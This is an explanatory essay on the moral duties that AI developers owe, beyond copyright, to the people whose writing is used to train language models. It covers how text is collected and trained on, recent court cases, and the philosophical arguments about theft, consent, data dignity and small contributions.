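# What AI developers owe, beyond copyright, to the people whose writing trained a model

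## How people's writing becomes training data, and what copyright leaves open

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a very large collection of writing that includes books, news, scientific papers, computer code and many conversations between strangers on public websites. Developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta assemble a corpus and train a model on it, without contacting most of the people who wrote the text.

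What developers owe those people has so far been mainly a matter for the courts. *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper that staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote for a hearing, counted more than 50 lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers under way in December 2025. These suits are usually about copyright, which is a specific legal right with a specific holder. A developer could respect that right fully and still treat someone badly. The moral question is wider because it concerns every writer in the corpus, from a novelist to someone who posted once on a forum, whether or not the developer broke the law.

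### From a forum post to a model

Suppose a woman called Ruth posts about a hundred words on a public forum for carers, under a username. She says that her brother has started drinking again since his divorce, gives his first name and the town where he lives, and asks how others have coped.

Eventually a web crawler reaches the page. A crawler is a program that fetches a page, saves a copy and follows its links to other pages. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also draw on Common Crawl, a free public archive of more than 300 billion web pages. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to skip, but the forum's operator writes that file, not Ruth. Some developers also buy access to text from websites, and some have downloaded collections of pirated books.

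Most of the saved page is menus, advertisements and buttons, which the developer's software strips out, keeping the running text. Filters then discard spam, pages in unwanted languages, and pages that score badly on an automatic quality measure. Ruth's post is fluent and on topic, so it would probably pass the filters. Her username is often lost because it appears outside the text of her post. The staff paper for the California legislators describes the scraped material as "scrubbed of attribution". Her brother's name and town are part of what she wrote, so they stay. Many developers run software that masks phone numbers and email addresses, but a first name in an ordinary sentence is much harder to detect.

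Next the developer removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, a common method breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words. It then measures the similarity of two documents as the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Above some threshold, often around 0.8, the software keeps only one of the pair. This would catch a second site that mirrors Ruth's page. It would probably miss a long discussion that quotes her post in full, because most of that page is different.

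The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole corpus. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developer may still have the web address of Ruth's page, but in ordinary pretraining the model receives only the tokens.

### What one text does to the model

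A training step works like this. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Say it has reached "my brother has started" and gives "drinking" a probability of 2 per cent. The next word in Ruth's post is in fact "drinking", and the training program scores the prediction. The usual score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, here −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. A probability of 50 per cent would have scored 0.7, and certainty would have scored zero. The program then works out, for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions), which direction of change would lower the score, and moves every parameter slightly that way:

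new value = old value − learning rate × average slope of the score over the batch

The learning rate is a small number, often well under a thousandth, so each step changes little. The slope is an average over a batch, the group of texts the program processes together. If a batch holds 4 million tokens and Ruth's post has 130, the post supplies about one thirty-thousandth of a single adjustment.

Developers of the leading models rarely publish the size of their training runs. The best-known figures come from unconfirmed reports about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to these reports, repeated by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained on roughly 10 trillion words, or 13 trillion tokens, using some 25,000 chips for nearly 100 days. With batches of 4 million tokens, that makes more than 3 million steps,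 each of which adjusts the model. Ruth's hundred words would be one part in a hundred billion of the text.

Her influence is also small because a model could learn most of what is in her post from thousands of others: that drinking often follows divorce, that people say "started drinking" more often than "started to be drinking", and that worried relatives tend to end their posts with a question. Removing her post from the corpus would leave the finished model practically the same, but removing every post in which people ask strangers for help would probably make it noticeably worse at that kind of conversation.

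Some texts have a much clearer effect on a model because it memorises them, meaning it can reproduce particular passages or details. This happens most with text that is duplicated or distinctive. A passage that occurs a thousand times in the corpus pushes the parameters the same way a thousand times, which is one reason developers remove duplicates. Models memorise distinctive text because the rest of the corpus doesn't help predict it. For example, a model can reduce its prediction error on what follows a rare surname only by encoding that particular continuation. By the GPT-4 figures, there were about seven training tokens for every parameter, so a model can store some of its corpus word for word, but not all of it.

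A model can memorise facts from a text without memorising its wording. A model that could never recite Ruth's post might still link an unusual name to a town and a drinking problem, especially if several posts made the same link. Researchers have extracted names and contact details from trained models. According to the California staff paper, there is no practical way to remove one work from a model after training, because what the model retains of it may be spread across billions of parameters. Anyone who wants to keep a detail out of a model therefore has to act mainly before training starts.

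### Writer, person described, host, developer

Four parties have a stake in Ruth's post. Ruth is the writer. Her brother is the person described, and he may not know the post exists. The company that runs the forum is the host, meaning the site, platform or publisher that made the text available. The developer may never have dealt with any of the other three if it took the page from a public archive.

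These parties overlap in some texts and not in others. Had Ruth written about her own drinking, she would have been both writer and person described. The legal right to control copying is a separate thing again, and it can rest with any of them or with nobody:

| Text | Writer | Person described | Host | Who usually holds the copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's forum post | Ruth | Her brother | The forum company | Ruth, who has licensed it to the forum |
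| Newspaper interview with a crime victim | A staff reporter | The victim | The newspaper's website | The newspaper |
| Novel | The novelist | Often nobody real | A publisher, or a pirate site | The novelist or the publisher |
| Encyclopedia article on Wikipedia | Many volunteers | The article's subject, if a person | The Wikimedia Foundation | The volunteers, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text with credit |
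| Letter from 1850 in an online archive | Someone long dead | The people the letter mentions | The archive | Usually nobody |

The victim supplied the substance of the interview but holds no right in the article, and the reporter who wrote it generally holds none either. If a developer pays the newspaper for its archive, both may get nothing.

### What copyright covers

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words a writer chose, from the moment she sets them down. It does not protect facts or ideas, and it expires. American law adds a defence called fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors together: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on its market. Developers argue that a novel entertains or informs readers, while training on it teaches a model patterns of language,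 and that training does not give the novel to anyone who would otherwise have bought it. Critics answer that models sometimes reproduce passages, so the models must have retained some of the protected expression.

Ruth has copyright in her post, but it would do her little good. In the United States a rights holder must register a work before suing over it, and hardly anybody registers forum posts. The market factor in fair use does not help her either, because she was never going to sell the post. Copyright serves people who make a living from their words, and Ruth might mind something other than lost income.

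Copyright also leaves a good deal out. When Ruth joined the forum, she accepted its terms of service. Such terms commonly leave the copyright with the writer but let the host copy the text and pass it on to others. The forum may therefore be free to sell a developer access to every post without infringing copyright, and Ruth may never find out. Her brother has no copyright claim, because the words are hers and copyright lets anyone restate the facts about him.

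Other writing is free to copy because its copyright has expired, because it never had any, or because the writer chose a permissive licence that allows reuse on light conditions. Legal permission and moral permission can still have different sources. *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit in July 2026, argues that because much First Nations cultural knowledge lies outside copyright, using it is "more ethically fraught, not less", since cultural rights and protocols apply whatever the statute covers. This argument does not automatically apply to a Victorian novel, whose author has no living community with rules about who may read it.

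Credit and privacy also fall largely outside copyright. American law gives writers no general right to be credited for their work, though many other countries recognise one. Copyright protection does not depend on how private a text is, so a stolen diary gets the same protection as a washing-machine manual. Data protection law, particularly in Europe, separately addresses some privacy concerns.

As of early December 2026, the law on training itself is unsettled in the United States, permissive with an opt-out in the European Union, and about to change in Australia. In June 2025 a US federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025), and Anthropic later settled with the authors. Another judge ruled for Meta the same month. Each decision rested on its own evidence, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.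 Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule, and it decided against the developer. It found no fair use in Ross Intelligence's training of a legal search tool, meant to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, on 2,243 Westlaw headnotes, which are editorial summaries of court decisions (Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026). The judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported. In October the Copyright Alliance (2026), a rights holders' group, was still opposing OpenAI's bid to win a large New York case without a trial. In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible text for automated analysis, which most lawyers take to include training, unless the rights holder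 has opted out. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders complain that these opt-outs do not work in practice. Australia ruled out a similar exception in October 2025, but by October 2026 its government was planning legislation to let developers train on authors' work without a licence, according to the Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026). The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) noted on 2 November that no text had appeared, and understood the options to include a statutory licence, under which the law itself grants permission, usually for a fee. Later that month a parliamentary inquiry backed finding a new way to compensate artists, Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported.

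### Four things a developer might owe

However those cases and bills turn out, a developer might have four duties to the people in its corpus. A duty to ask would mean getting permission from the writer, or someone entitled to speak for her, before using a text. A duty to credit would mean naming the writer or the source, perhaps in a public record of the corpus or beside an answer that draws on the text. A duty to pay would mean sharing some of the model's earnings with them. A duty to protect would mean keeping private details from people the writer, or the person described, never meant to tell.

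Someone can be owed one of these and not the others. Ruth may want neither money nor her name on anything, and care only that nobody connects her brother with the drinking. A novelist may want both payment and credit, and have no secrets in the text. Paying the forum a fair price for its archive may give the forum what it is owed, but it does nothing for the brother. The developer could hardly ask him, since it has only his first name and a town.

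## Whether training takes something that belongs to the writer

Many writers and artists call AI training theft. They usually mean that a developer has taken something of theirs, whatever a court decides about copyright, and rarely mean the crime. To support this claim, they need an unusual moral property right, one that forbids a developer to train on a novel without permission but leaves a student free to read the same novel, learn from it and write something influenced by it. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, describes this as the central challenge of the debate.

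Image generators such as Midjourney provoked the first big protests, so the philosophers who took up the question wrote mostly about pictures. Much, but not all, of their reasoning applies to prose.

### Heist, plagiarism and labour

Trystan Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* (2024) distinguishes the things protesters mean by "theft." Some talk of a heist, as a 2023 open letter from artists and journalists did. Goetze reads this as emphasis, because a heist deprives the owner of an object and the artists still have their pictures, just as Ruth still has her forum post.

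Others mean plagiarism, which Goetze defines as wrongly claiming to have made what someone else made. Image models do sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, and a user could pass the result off as her own, but this is uncommon. A student who hands in a generated picture as homework also plagiarises, though the wrong is deceiving the teacher. Imitating a style is a harder case. In 2022 users of the generator Stable Diffusion found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, to their requests produced better fantasy scenes. Rutkowski says that interest in his commissioned work then fell. Goetze takes the harm seriously, but beginners have always imitated painters they admire, so imitating styles can't show that every use of a generator is theft.

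The charge Goetze ends up defending is theft of labour. Karl Marx used a similar phrase for employers who pay workers less than the value of what they produce. That can't be the complaint here, since the illustrators never worked for Midjourney. Goetze borrows a comparison from a digital artist's tweet instead. A baker has to buy wheat, but AI developers have built robots that fly to the farmer's field, harvest the wheat and carry it off without asking. To explain why the wheat is the farmer's and the picture is the artist's, Goetze turns to John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. In steps, the argument runs:

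1. Each person owns herself, and therefore owns her labour.
2. When she works on materials she is entitled to use, she mixes her labour with them and comes to own the result.
3. Writing and drawing are labour, and their raw materials (language, ideas, shared stories) are open to everybody.
4. So a writer owns what she writes.
5. Taking what someone owns, without permission, to make a product of one's own is theft.
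6. Developers do this when they train on scraped work.

Robert Nozick challenged the idea that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. He asked in 1974 whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. Goetze sets this problem aside and assumes that somebody can give a workable account of mixing. Another objection is that labour earns property because it is unpleasant, while creative work is a pleasure. Goetze replies that people who enjoy farming still own their crops, and that much of an artist's work is miserable.

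The fifth step is the weak one. A novelist can still sell a novel after a model has been trained on it, whereas a farmer can't sell wheat that has been taken. So the argument works only if ownership covers every use of a thing, including uses that leave it with its owner, and ownership doesn't normally extend that far. The farmer has no claim against a painter who paints his field. A restaurant beside a theatre may get most of its customers from the theatre, but it doesn't owe the theatre a share of its takings. The wheat comparison is persuasive largely because a model can't exist without training data, just as bread can't exist without wheat, but this shows only that the writing was valuable to the developer. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) criticises the inference from value to ownership as the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy.

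A defender of Goetze could answer that developers do more than look, because they copy the whole work. The law professor Oren Bracha thinks this is irrelevant even in copyright, because making a copy that nobody will ever read for its expression uses nothing that copyright protects. The copying seems morally irrelevant, too, when a developer copies a public page and uses the copy only in training, but not when it downloads a book from a pirate site when it could have bought one. In that case, though, the wrong is in how the developer got the book, and it would be the same if the developer had never trained a model on it.

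### People learn by reading too

Goetze sees that if using writing without permission is theft, most literature could be theft too. Novelists learn to write from other people's novels, most of them still in copyright, without asking first. If that isn't theft, the developer's use doesn't seem to be theft either.

The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, describes the usual form of this objection. In this argument, people may learn from copyrighted work and then make new work, and an AI program does the same, except that it takes in far more, far faster. Neither quantity nor speed matters morally, so the company that builds the program does nothing wrong. Richard Busch, a lawyer who represents musicians, made the same objection to NPR, asking how a program differs from a human brain that listens to music and then makes something influenced by it.

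One could answer this version of the objection by saying that a model is nothing like a student. A better version avoids the comparison by focusing on the people who build and use the model. They may learn from anything they can lawfully read, and they may use machines to do it. A historian can count the words in ten thousand letters by computer, and a dictionary-maker can search a million pages for uses of a verb. Neither asks the writers for permission, and hardly anyone thinks they should.

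In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in the answer, Perault (2026) argues that people are free to read, analyse and build on lawfully accessible information, and that the web grew on that understanding. A search engine copies every page it indexes and could never have negotiated with every publisher. A rule against machine learning from public text could also stop a person from asking a model to summarise an article she is entitled to read. If training needed licences, the largest companies could afford them but start-ups couldn't. Perault accepts some limits: developers shouldn't bypass paywalls, and models shouldn't produce infringing copies.

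The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, shares investors' worry about concentration. It points to Ross Intelligence, the legal search company that lost at the Third Circuit in September. Ross had first tried to license Westlaw's material. An owner who can refuse permission can keep a rival out, with no benefit to the public.

Copyhype, a blog that defends copyright, has a good answer to the point about start-ups. It argues that nobody says paying engineers, chip-makers and power companies threatens competition, so authors shouldn't be the only suppliers who have to work for nothing. But this doesn't address the freedom to learn. An engineer gives up her time and a power company gives up its electricity, but a writer gives up nothing by being read, and whether she may charge for this kind of reading is still in dispute.

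*Position* (2026) attacks the comparison with search. A search index sends readers to the book, while a generative model can produce something they buy instead of the book. This distinguishes a chatbot from a search engine but not from a novelist, since someone who reads five hundred thrillers and writes a better one also takes sales from the people she learned from.

The least plausible premise in the Prindle Institute's argument is that quantity never matters. A neighbour who notices you leaving the house does nothing wrong, but one who logs every departure for ten years does. *Unsettled Law* (2024) points out that a person who copied every book she read would have a few thousand at most, while Books3, a collection that developers have used for training, held nearly 200,000. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases disagreed about whether quantity matters. In the Anthropic case, William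 Alsup likened the authors' complaint to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. According to *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025), the judge in the Meta case rejected that comparison because he thought models could dilute the market for human writing and weaken the incentive to create.

The judge in the Meta case seems to have the stronger argument, but it concerns the model's later effect on writers' incomes. A developer who trained on a million books and released nothing that competes with them would not cause this harm. So the scale of training can support a complaint about lost livelihoods without showing that the developer took anything.

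### Consent, distribution and the colonial pattern

Goetze responds by offering three ethical differences between a developer and a human borrower, leaving aside differences in how minds and machines work.

One argument concerns consent. Artists don't ask each other's permission because they share work on the understanding that other artists will learn from it. There was no such understanding about building models, so developers have to ask. Goetze cites Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who hold that taking information from others is wrong unless a norm allows it, so that secretly copying someone's notes is wrong even if good comes of it. Goetze compares the case to Facebook, whose users shared details of their lives to keep up with friends and found that the company was using those details to target advertisements.

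This argument has a good deal of force, and Ruth's post, which she wrote for other carers, is a nearly perfect example of it. But it doesn't depend on ownership, since her brother, who wrote nothing and owns nothing in the post, could make the same complaint. It also depends on what the default is when people have not yet settled on a rule. Perault assumes that public text is open unless someone closes it, and Spiekermann and colleagues assume the reverse. People's long tolerance of search engines gives some support to Perault's view, although search engines sent visitors back. Someone who posted in 2012 could not have foreseen language models, while someone who posts publicly now very likely knows about them. The claim that nobody expected this therefore becomes less true every year, though knowing about a practice is not the same as agreeing to it.

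Goetze's next difference concerns distribution. Locke thought that a person could take things from the common stock only if she left "enough, and as good" for others. Training doesn't use up pictures, so the condition doesn't strictly apply. Goetze keeps the idea behind it and adds John Rawls's principle that unequal shares of goods such as income and opportunity must benefit the worst off to be just. Image generators take work from artists, many of them badly paid, and the gains go to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Goetze thinks royalties wouldn't fix this, because a generator works so fast that it would still stifle the competition.

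Suppose, though, that an illustrator has never put a picture online. Nobody trained on her work, but she loses the same commissions as her colleagues. Or suppose a developer trains only on old books and on new ones whose authors agreed, and the model writes just as well, so working novelists lose as much as before. Nothing was taken in either case, so if these losses are unjust, taking can't be what makes them unjust. Applying Rawls's principle fully would also mean counting the people who use these systems, some of whom are poorer than the illustrators.

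The last difference is historical. Goetze borrows Shoshana Zuboff's idea of a conquest pattern, in which a powerful party seizes a resource, declares a right to it and profits from it, while the people it came from face ruin. Zuboff finds the pattern both in the Spanish conquest of Central America and in Google's early use of the web. The comparison describes the imbalance of power well, and the habit of announcing an entitlement after the fact, but it is circular as an argument that training is theft. Seizing land was robbery because the land already belonged to people and they lost it. The parallel therefore assumes that writers own what a model learns from their work and lose something when it learns, which is the point in dispute. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, discusses a related claim that avoids this circularity, that training encloses a data commons, which would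 give the public a stake in AI without any one writer owning a piece of it.

### Displacement, free-riding and control of a style

In *Is AI Art Theft?* (2024), Eric Shoemaker argues that AI art involves no theft, using the example of an imagined artist, David Davidson. David makes a modest living from commissions and shares his work on social media. His fans start posting pictures that Midjourney has made in his style. One fan, who has commissioned a drawing of Sherlock Holmes playing chess with Watson, posts Midjourney's version of the scene, made in seconds, while David is still finishing his own. David then learns that the developer trained Midjourney on everything he had posted up to about a year earlier. Shoemaker thinks David has three complaints, and that people go wrong by failing to distinguish them.

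David may lose his living. Shoemaker takes this complaint of economic displacement seriously but finds nothing in it specific to artists. Power looms ruined skilled weavers without using their ideas or property, and a weaver deserved help as much as an illustrator does. Shoemaker thinks Goetze's argument about distribution is really a complaint about displacement, and the case of the illustrator who never went online suggests he is right.

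The free-riding complaint is that David also did the work of creating a style and finding an audience for it, yet Midjourney collects the reward. Shoemaker tests this complaint by comparing copyright with patents. A US patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling the invention, and it is correspondingly hard to get. The invention must be new, useful and not obvious, and only about 56 per cent of applications between 1996 and 2005 ended in a patent. Copyright has no such requirements, but in exchange it mainly forbids copying. If David could charge for every benefit that others draw from his pictures, he would have protection as broad as a patent's without meeting a patent's requirements. So would every other artist, including all those he learned from. Shoemaker expects that struggling artists would then pay the owners of large catalogues far more than they themselves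 collected.

*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a right limited to AI training, a "learnright" over the use of one's work, on the ground that machines can process such vast amounts. Shoemaker has no objection in principle to weighing a narrow right as policy, though he expects consumers to gain more from cheap pictures than artists lose. But he denies that the free-riding complaint supports such a right, because human artists free-ride in the same way, and a rule that excuses them and catches only machines is ad hoc. He is right about the complaint, but a rule can be sensible without following from anyone's ownership. Many countries restrict trawlers more tightly than anglers to protect fish stocks, not because of any difference in who owns the fish.

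The third complaint is about control. David doesn't want pictures in his style to advertise causes he hates. Shoemaker responds with Immanuel Kant's 1785 argument that a book is its author speaking to the public, so a publisher who prints it without permission makes the author speak against his will. Shoemaker says training doesn't do this, because it has no audience. Nor does the model do it by producing a new picture, unless the picture closely reproduces one of David's or somebody passes it off as his. Passing off is wrong, but the person who does it is responsible, and could have done the same with a paintbrush. A power to forbid mere resemblance would restrict human imitators as well as machines. Inference Magazine's *Bohemians at the Gate* makes the same point about Kawano, a painter who borrowed from Mondrian. If Mondrian had owned too much of his style, parts of painting would have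 been closed to everyone who came after him.

Shoemaker concludes that the grievance is serious but that "theft" is the wrong name for it. He compares AI pictures to an invasive plant. Native plants also grow in soil that others made, but they leave room for each other. He would rather see a radical expansion of public funding for the arts than stronger copyright. Past copyright extensions have not given most artists a living.

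### Freedom of thought and the gallery door

James McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training*, published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, is an attempt to find a rule that stops developers and spares readers without being ad hoc. By Bozenhard's account, McIntyre defines learning as the extraction of patterns from information. People and models both do that, and he sees no difference between the two kinds of learning that would obviously matter morally. So he looks for the difference in what rights the learner has. His abstract, in PhAI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), from a conference on the philosophy of AI, gives the outline:

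1. Suppose that creators have property rights over the use of their work, broad enough to cover learning from it, and that these rights hold against people and machines alike.
2. People have a right to freedom of thought, which usually outweighs those property rights.
3. AI systems have no right to freedom of thought.
4. So when a company trains a model, nothing outweighs the property rights, and the company needs permission.

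This is cleverer than a special exemption for humans. The property right applies equally to everybody, but a right that everyone already grants human readers lets them use the writing despite it.

Perault would reply that the people who use the model have freedom of thought, even if the model doesn't. The historian's word-counting software has no rights either, and she doesn't need permission to run it on each letter. McIntyre could answer that the software helps her think about those letters, whereas nobody at the developer thinks about Ruth's post during training. That answer works for training itself, but it is less convincing for the finished model, which millions of people use to think with and which would be worse if the developer had to leave out the writing of everyone it couldn't reach.

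The bigger difficulty is the opening supposition that creators have such far-reaching rights. Bozenhard reports that McIntyre ends up doubting it because of what authorship is. That doubt seems sound, because if creators had these rights, everyone who learned something from a poem would be crossing the poet's boundary and would need a right of her own to excuse it. People don't normally think of reading that way.

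McIntyre therefore puts more weight on an argument that doesn't depend on such rights. An art gallery may let visitors look at the paintings but forbid photography. This restricts a copying technology without limiting anyone's freedom to look, remember or take inspiration. McIntyre argues that a website may likewise admit ordinary browsers and refuse crawlers that gather text for AI training. Even without a general right over how others use their work, creators keep a right to say which technologies may copy it.

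Bozenhard's objection is that the gallery has this right and the painter doesn't. McIntyre had noticed this gap and argued that creators sometimes have enough leverage to make a gallery or a site protect them. Bozenhard thinks this is true of a few famous artists. The rest depend on galleries to be seen at all, and on the large platforms even more. Meta trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. A site owner that can block crawlers can also let them in, or train on the posts itself. Ruth's forum could block crawlers or sell copies of its posts, and she would have no say in either.

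A second weakness of the analogy is that a condition of entry binds only visitors. A developer who takes Ruth's page from a public archive never visited the forum, and is more like someone who buys a photograph that another person took before the sign went up. Books have no entrance where a sign could be posted, but publishers have tried printing one inside. Penguin Random House puts a notice in its books that forbids their use in AI training. *Why Training AI Can't Be IP Theft* (giovanh, 2025) discusses this notice while opposing any such "learning right". Perault recalls an American publisher who, in the early twentieth century, printed in a book that nobody might resell it for less than a dollar. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the notice. A notice can't create a right that the writer lacked, but it does make her wishes clear to the developer, so ignoring them is harder to excuse.

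### Inspirational responsibility

Bozenhard's alternative starts from people's responsibility for what they do with other people's work, which he calls inspirational responsibility. It is partly moral, covering whether the borrower gave credit and respected the other person's interests, and partly aesthetic, covering whether she made anything of what she borrowed. Critics praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer in *Ulysses*, blame plagiarists, and might blame a fan fiction writer who added nothing. Bozenhard thinks this responsibility extends even to reading. Someone who reads a book of misogynistic jokes may have to explain why, but nobody asks a model that extracted patterns from the same book to explain itself, because AI systems are not persons and can't answer for anything. Creative work depends on people who can, since without them concern for originality, attribution and trust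 between colleagues would erode. He argues that this is a reason to restrict machine learning but not human learning.

The difference he describes is real, but it is not clear what it forbids. A camera can't answer for a photograph either, so we usually expect the photographer to. Developers are organisations of people who chose the corpus and can be asked to justify that choice. Bozenhard considers this reply but worries that responsibility would then be spread so widely that there would be too much of it to be useful. Newspapers and film studios handle that organisational problem every day. If answerability is what matters, a developer could provide it by keeping records of what it used and giving reasons for using it, without needing each writer's permission.

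The argument also lacks a step from the value of a practice to a right that belongs to a particular writer. Healthy creative habits are good for everyone, so losing them would wrong the public at least as much as it would wrong Ruth. Bozenhard acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out what concrete property right would follow.

### What changes when the work is text

Goetze ends the paper by extending its verdict to ChatGPT and to any system built on text gathered without consent. The Lockean part of the argument applies poorly to language models. Goetze lists language, concepts, ideas and stories among the building blocks that no one can own, and a language model gets most of what it learns from these. Locke's argument gives Ruth no claim to the common turns of phrase that a model picks up from her post. The argument is stronger for a passage that the model can repeat word for word, because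 the product still contains the particular result of someone's labour.

Memorised passages are also a problem for Shoemaker's argument. He compares an image model to a notebook in which a visitor to the Louvre has recorded general facts about the sculptures, such as their heights, materials and curves, for a friend who sculpts. The notebook contains no sculpture. A language model also stores mostly generalities, but it stores some whole paragraphs from books too, and for those paragraphs his premise that the model keeps no copies is false. Kant's theory was about books, so it fits these cases well. A chatbot that gives a reader a chapter without the author's permission does more or less what Kant's pirate publisher did.

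Style matters less for writing than for pictures, and most writers in a corpus have no style that anyone would ask for by name. A columnist or novelist with a recognisable voice is in David Davidson's position, though, and false attribution can hurt her more, since readers will hold her responsible for opinions that a model made up. But if Hemingway's heirs had owned the short declarative sentence, many people would have had to write differently.

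Displacement is just as uneven. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* gives the case of news publishers, who may lose advertising income when a chatbot paraphrases their reporting and readers no longer visit the site. The paraphrase can be legal. Translators and copywriters, like illustrators, can lose work. Ruth can't, because she was never selling anything, and neither were most people who have posted online. A theory that bases the whole wrong on lost income doesn't cover them.

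Consent is the part of Goetze's case that carries over almost unchanged, and its absence seems to be one of some writers' main objections. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a preliminary study of queer and disabled fiction writers, found that they thought AI writing tools unethical mainly because developers had trained them on pirated work. They also had little use for the tools because they wrote to express something of their own. The site that hosted one writer's stories had told the writer that someone had probably scraped everything on it. The study covered a few writers from a particular community, so it can't show what most writers think. Still, they object to having their work taken without being asked or told, and a developer could do that without costing a writer any sales or stealing anything the writer owned.

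## Data dignity and the claims of many small contributors

A developer that steals nothing from writers might still owe them something, much as a person may owe a good turn to a neighbour who helped her prosper. The best-known attempt to define such a debt is data dignity, a proposal by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl. They hold that people deserve acknowledgement, and perhaps payment, for the data on which digital systems depend.

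### From micropayments to language models

Lanier set out the idea in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, with search engines and social networks in mind. Their users supplied the data and got free services in return, while most of the wealth went to whoever ran the largest computers. Lanier traced part of the problem to the web's one-way links, which leave a page with no record of who has linked to it or copied from it. He proposed two-way links, so that information would always lead back to its source, and automatic micropayments to the source whenever somebody used it. He wanted freelancing to bring people wealth as well as income, according to Nieman Lab's *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments* (2013).

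In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl, turned this into an economic argument. Companies treat data as capital, which they create by observing willing people. The group wants them to treat it at least partly as labour, which would spread the gains more widely and give people a reason to take care over the data they supply. In a companion piece with the same title, Lanier and Weyl attribute the low price of data to monopsony, a market with so few buyers that they can keep prices down. They suggest that "data labor unions" could call strikes and certify the quality of members' data. They also raise the idea of a minimum data wage, but admit that it is hard to see how one would work when people enjoy the work.

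This explanation fits Facebook better than it fits a language model. Facebook offers its users a service in exchange for their data. A developer that takes Ruth's post from a public archive offers her nothing and gives her no chance to hold out for more, so the problem is that no market exists.

Lanier applied data dignity to language models in a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, *There Is No A.I.* He thinks of a model as "an innovative form of social collaboration" rather than a new mind, and compares GPT-4 to a much larger Wikipedia whose contents a program has blended using statistics. When a model produced something valuable, software would trace the people whose work had most distinctively influenced that output. Lanier imagines a user who asks for an animated film of her children among talking cats in an oil-painted world. The software might identify certain oil painters, cat portraitists,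 voice actors and writers as essential to the film. They would be acknowledged and might also be paid.

This argument relies heavily on the word "collaboration." Collaborators usually owe each other things because of what they agreed to do. Wikipedia's editors know they are writing an encyclopedia together, but Ruth had no idea she was helping to build a chatbot. Lanier is right that the model depends on her and people like her, and that it is misleading to treat it as the company's unaided invention. But that dependence doesn't mean they agreed to collaborate.

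Lanier also concedes that his system might not account for the billions of people whose contributions were "ambient", such as those whose sentences helped a model learn grammar. At first it might count only the few special contributors to each output. The rest would have to wait for unions, guilds and similar bodies to bargain for them. Advocates call these bodies mediators of individual data, or data trusts. Ruth is about as ambient as a writer can be, so data dignity in its early form would not help her as it would the cat portraitists.

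### Drops of water

If the developer had left out Ruth's post, the model would be practically the same, so on one view she contributed nothing and has no claim on the developer. But the same argument applies to almost every writer in turn. It would follow that the developer owes nothing to any of them, even though it would have no model without their combined writing.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected what he called the share-of-the-total view, which credits each participant with a fixed fraction of what the group achieves. Suppose that four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing together on a platform that raises a lift. If you are one of the four, this view credits you with 25 lives. But if a fifth person is ready to take your place and you could save ten other people on your own, you should obviously go, because the hundred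 will be saved either way.

Parfit was asking what a person should do, so his argument does less damage to Ruth's claim than it seems to, even though thousands of other posts could have replaced hers. The difference one person makes is a good guide to where she should go next, but the miners shouldn't use it to decide whom to thank. If you stay on the platform and the lift comes up, they should thank the four people who stood there, not the fifth who would have done it if necessary.

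Another of Parfit's cases is closer in scale to a corpus. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, and each of a thousand other people has a pint of water to pour into a cart, from which the wounded will drink equal shares. One pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. As Shrader-Frechette (1987) explains, Parfit thought an act can be right or wrong because of its effects even when they are imperceptible. One explanation he gave in 1984 was that each act belongs to a set of acts that together do great good or harm.

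Parfit later changed his mind. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) argued that the effects of single acts are enough. A thousandth of a pint for each of a thousand men adds up to a pint, so each person has a good reason to pour. He asked readers to suppose that the cart already had water in it, either rain from a gutter or water that other people had poured in. He could not see how the source would affect whether he should add his own.

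The explanation matters for Ruth because the size of her post's effect is relevant only if her claim rests on that effect, rather than on her membership of a group. Parfit notes that once the cart is full, an extra pint overflows and nobody has any reason to add one. Training on text falls between a full cart and one with plenty of room, because each addition does a little less than the one before. Researchers consistently find such diminishing returns as a corpus grows.

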